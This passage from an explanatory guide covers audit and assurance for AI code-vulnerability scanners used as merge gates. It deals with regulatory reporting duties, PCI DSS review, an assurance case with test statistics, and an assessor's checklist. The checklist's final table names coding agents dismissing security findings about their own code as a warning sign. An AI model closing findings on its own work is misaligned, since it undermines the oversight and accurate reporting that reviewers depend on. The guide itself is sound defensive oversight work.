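A manufacturer that learns someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. As adopted in 2024, the act applies these reporting duties from September 11, 2026, and most of its other duties from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers must keep technical documentation, including reports of the tests that show conformity, for at least ten years or for the product's support period, whichever is longer. A company that relies on scanner tests to show conformity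 should keep those results for the same period.

The act does not usually cover an ordinary website, but it treats online processing that a product needs in order to work as part of the product. The accounts service in the running example could therefore be covered if the company also sells an app that depends on it.

PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, is more specific about code review. Under Requirement 6.2.3 of version 4.0.1, a business must review its custom software before release to find and correct potential coding vulnerabilities. The review must look for both existing and emerging kinds of vulnerability. Requirement 6.2.3.1 adds that "if manual code reviews are performed", the reviewer must know code review and secure coding and must not be the code's author, and management must approve the change before release.

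The word "if" suggests that an automated review alone can satisfy 6.2.3. A team that relies only on an AI scanner should expect the assessor to ask which vulnerabilities it looks for, and should have test results for each type. If the team reports a manual review instead, an AI scanner can't be the reviewer, because 6.2.3.1 requires an individual.

### An assurance case for a blocking scanner

An assurance case brings together a claim, the argument for it, the evidence and the remaining doubts. Safety engineers write them for systems such as railways and nuclear plants. A folder of test reports has no argument, so a reader can't tell which report supports which claim, or what would make a claim false.

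In the running example, the team switched to a newer model in February. Suppose it calls the result configuration 15 and makes this claim:

> Until March 1, 2027, the merge gate may block changes to the payments and accounts repositories on high-severity findings from configuration 15. A person will still review every change, and the rule-based scanner will still run.

The argument is that blocking is worthwhile if the scanner catches most flaws of the two chosen types and enough of its blocks are correct. The test results have to apply to the scanner that runs at the gate, and the team has to be able to notice if its performance declines. Because the scanner can still fail, the code also needs another check for flaws the scanner misses.

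| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner finds at least 80% of new flaws of each type | It found 57 of 60 SQL injections (95% interval 86% to 98%) and 56 of 60 missing permission checks (84% to 97%) | Some test flaws are planted and may be too easy |
| At least a quarter of its blocks are right | It flagged 10 of 300 clean changes, so about 37% of blocks should be right if 2% of changes contain a flaw | The false-alarm rate could be as high as 6%, which would lower the share to 24% |
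| The gate uses configuration 15 | The gate rejects scans whose records don't match | The provider supplies the model name |
| The team would notice a decline | A weekly test of 40 hidden cases raises an alarm if the scanner finds 33 or fewer | One run has a 71% chance of catching a fall from 94% to 80%, and less chance of catching a smaller one |
| Missed flaws meet another check | The hosting service's log shows a human approval for every merge | Reviewers may read less carefully after a clean scan |

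Writing down the doubts shows that the minimum in the second row is too high. The best estimate is well above a quarter, but the evidence doesn't support a minimum of a quarter with 95% confidence. The team can lower its claim to a fifth, or it can count how many blocks people later confirm as correct. If they confirm 34 of the first 80, the interval runs from 32% to 53%, which supports the original minimum.

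The company requires the scanner to find at least 90% of missing permission checks, and on average it did. The claim in the assurance case is only 80%, because a scanner with a true recall of 84% could plausibly have found 56 of 60.

To address the doubt about reviewers, the team can plant flaws in some of the changes sent for review and compare how many the reviewers catch after a clean scan with how many they catch without seeing a scan result. Someone has to withdraw those changes before they merge so that the planted flaws never reach the product.

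If the team later lets a clean scan approve changes without human review, the last row will no longer be true, and the team will need to make a new case for the claim.

An assurance case can also become a formality. After a British Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case was full of errors. The people preparing it had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A team whose scanner has run for a year without a known incident could easily make the same assumption. It helps to have someone outside the team write the doubts, and to keep each doubt open until evidence resolves it.

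### Keeping the case current

An assurance case written in February can be wrong by March if the provider changes the AI model. The Continuous Assurance Framework, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, is meant to solve this problem for autonomous systems. It links the assurance case to formal verification, which uses mathematics to check a model of the system. When a specification or verification result changes, a software plug-in regenerates the argument that depends on it.

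The framework is meant to cover design, operation and later updates, but its designers have implemented only the design phase, which they demonstrated on a nuclear inspection robot scenario. Its handling of changes during operation is still a proposal. The automatic links would suit a merge gate, but nobody has a comparable proof of which flaws a language model will find, so test results would have to replace the proofs. Lupo and colleagues' policy tree already uses stored test results.

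Automatic updates can refresh the figures in a case while its reasoning goes out of date. In the example, a program could update "57 of 60" every week without detecting that reviewers had begun approving changes within seconds. A configuration change already voids the test results, and the team should attach similar triggers to the other supporting claims. A missed weekly test should suspend the claim that the team would notice a decline. An edit to the approval rules or a sharp fall in review times should suspend the claim about other checks.

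### When the auditor gets a different result

Auditors often test a control by repeating it themselves. They should get the same findings from a pinned rule-based scanner but may not from an AI scanner, as the earlier repeatability tests showed. Suppose the gate blocked a change in January because of a missing permission check that the scanner finds in 80% of scans. An auditor who scans the same change once has a 20% chance of not reproducing the finding, even if the scanner hasn't changed.

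Villa argues in *What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI* that AI models can't reliably certify their own probabilistic output, and that the SSDF should require automated, independent verification. This is a reasonable objection to using an AI scanner as a control. Villa works for Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, but the argument doesn't depend on which company's tool provides the verification.

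Human review has a similar weakness, since a reviewer might catch a flaw one day and miss it another, yet auditors accept a record that a person approved a change. But a person can explain the decision and be held responsible for it, while a model asked months later can only produce a new explanation.

One reply to the objection is to keep the scanner's raw output. The auditor can check the output's hash, then apply the stored severity threshold and gate rule to it. These are ordinary programs, so they should reproduce the original decision exactly. If an AI coordinator filters the findings, as at Cloudflare, the auditor can inspect its stored answer but can't expect to reproduce it. Retained output shows that the gate followed its rules on the day, but not that the model's answer was right.

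The auditor also has to know that the records are complete. Since they are machine-readable, a program can compare the hosting service's full list of merges with the scan records and report every gap. Checking a sample of 25 merges isn't enough, because if 5% of merges have no valid scan, there is a 28% chance that the sample will contain none of them.

Another reply is to reproduce the scanner's performance statistically. The auditor runs the whole test set again and compares the score with the range that the team recorded. Both sides need to agree on the acceptable range beforehand, because even an unchanged scanner will sometimes fall outside the range of its earlier scores. Suppose the team has run the test $n$ times under the same conditions. Each of the $n+1$ runs, including the auditor's, is equally likely to have the lowest or the highest score, so the chance that the auditor's run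 sets a new low or high is at most

$$\frac{2}{n+1}.$$

With ten earlier runs, the chance that an unchanged scanner scores outside their range can be as high as 18%, so a score just outside it is weak evidence of a problem. With 39 earlier runs, the chance is at most 5%. Tied scores lower the chance.

If the new score falls within the range, the auditor has good evidence that the scanner performs about as well on those cases today as it did before. That doesn't establish how it performed in between, and the result may not apply to kinds of flaw missing from the test set. If the provider has retired the old model, nobody can rerun the test on it, and the auditor has to rely on stored results.

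The team can also run a pinned rule-based scanner as a baseline. The auditor can repeat its scans exactly and confirm that the gate stopped every flaw the rules detect. This sets a minimum level of protection that doesn't depend on a language model. But the baseline provides no evidence about flaws the rules can't express, such as many missing permission checks, and the team may have bought the AI scanner to find those.

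Using all three methods makes sense because they cover different parts of the audit. The stored output covers past decisions, the repeated test covers current performance, and the rules provide a repeatable minimum. The number of flaws the AI scanner missed in the past year remains an estimate, and the quarterly audit of clean results is the best evidence for it.

### What an assessor should ask for

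An assessor should choose the examples, because a team can prepare a perfect record for one change it picked itself. Asking for at least one failure also helps, since a team that really monitors its scanner will probably have some to show.

| Ask for | A good answer contains | Signs of a paper exercise |
|---|---|---|
| The claim for the scanner | Role, flaw types, repositories, configuration, minimum scores and end date | "AI checks all our code" |
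| Test results | Scores and intervals for each flaw type, the source of the cases, and a list of misses | One overall score, or only the supplier's benchmark |
| The scan record for a merge the assessor picks | Actual model, completion status, raw output and a valid signature | A screenshot, or only the name of the requested model |
| Every merge without a valid scan | A complete list with reasons, checked against the hosting service's log | "There are none", with no list of merges to compare |
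| The history of configuration changes | Dates and retests, including tests of fallback models | A hosted scanner with no recorded changes and no monitor that could detect one |
| The last alarm | When it sounded, what the team restricted and which changes it scanned again | No alarms, and nobody who can explain the limits |
| An escaped vulnerability | The original scan record, the cause and a new test case | No known escapes, and no audits of clean results |
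| Dismissals and overrides | A named person, a reason, an end date for each exception, and a rechecked sample | Coding agents closing findings about their own code |
| The doubts in the assurance case | Some written by an outsider, and some still open | Every doubt closed on the day before the audit |
| A new run of the test set | A range agreed beforehand, and an investigation if the score falls outside it | A range chosen after the run, or a refusal because "AI results always vary" |
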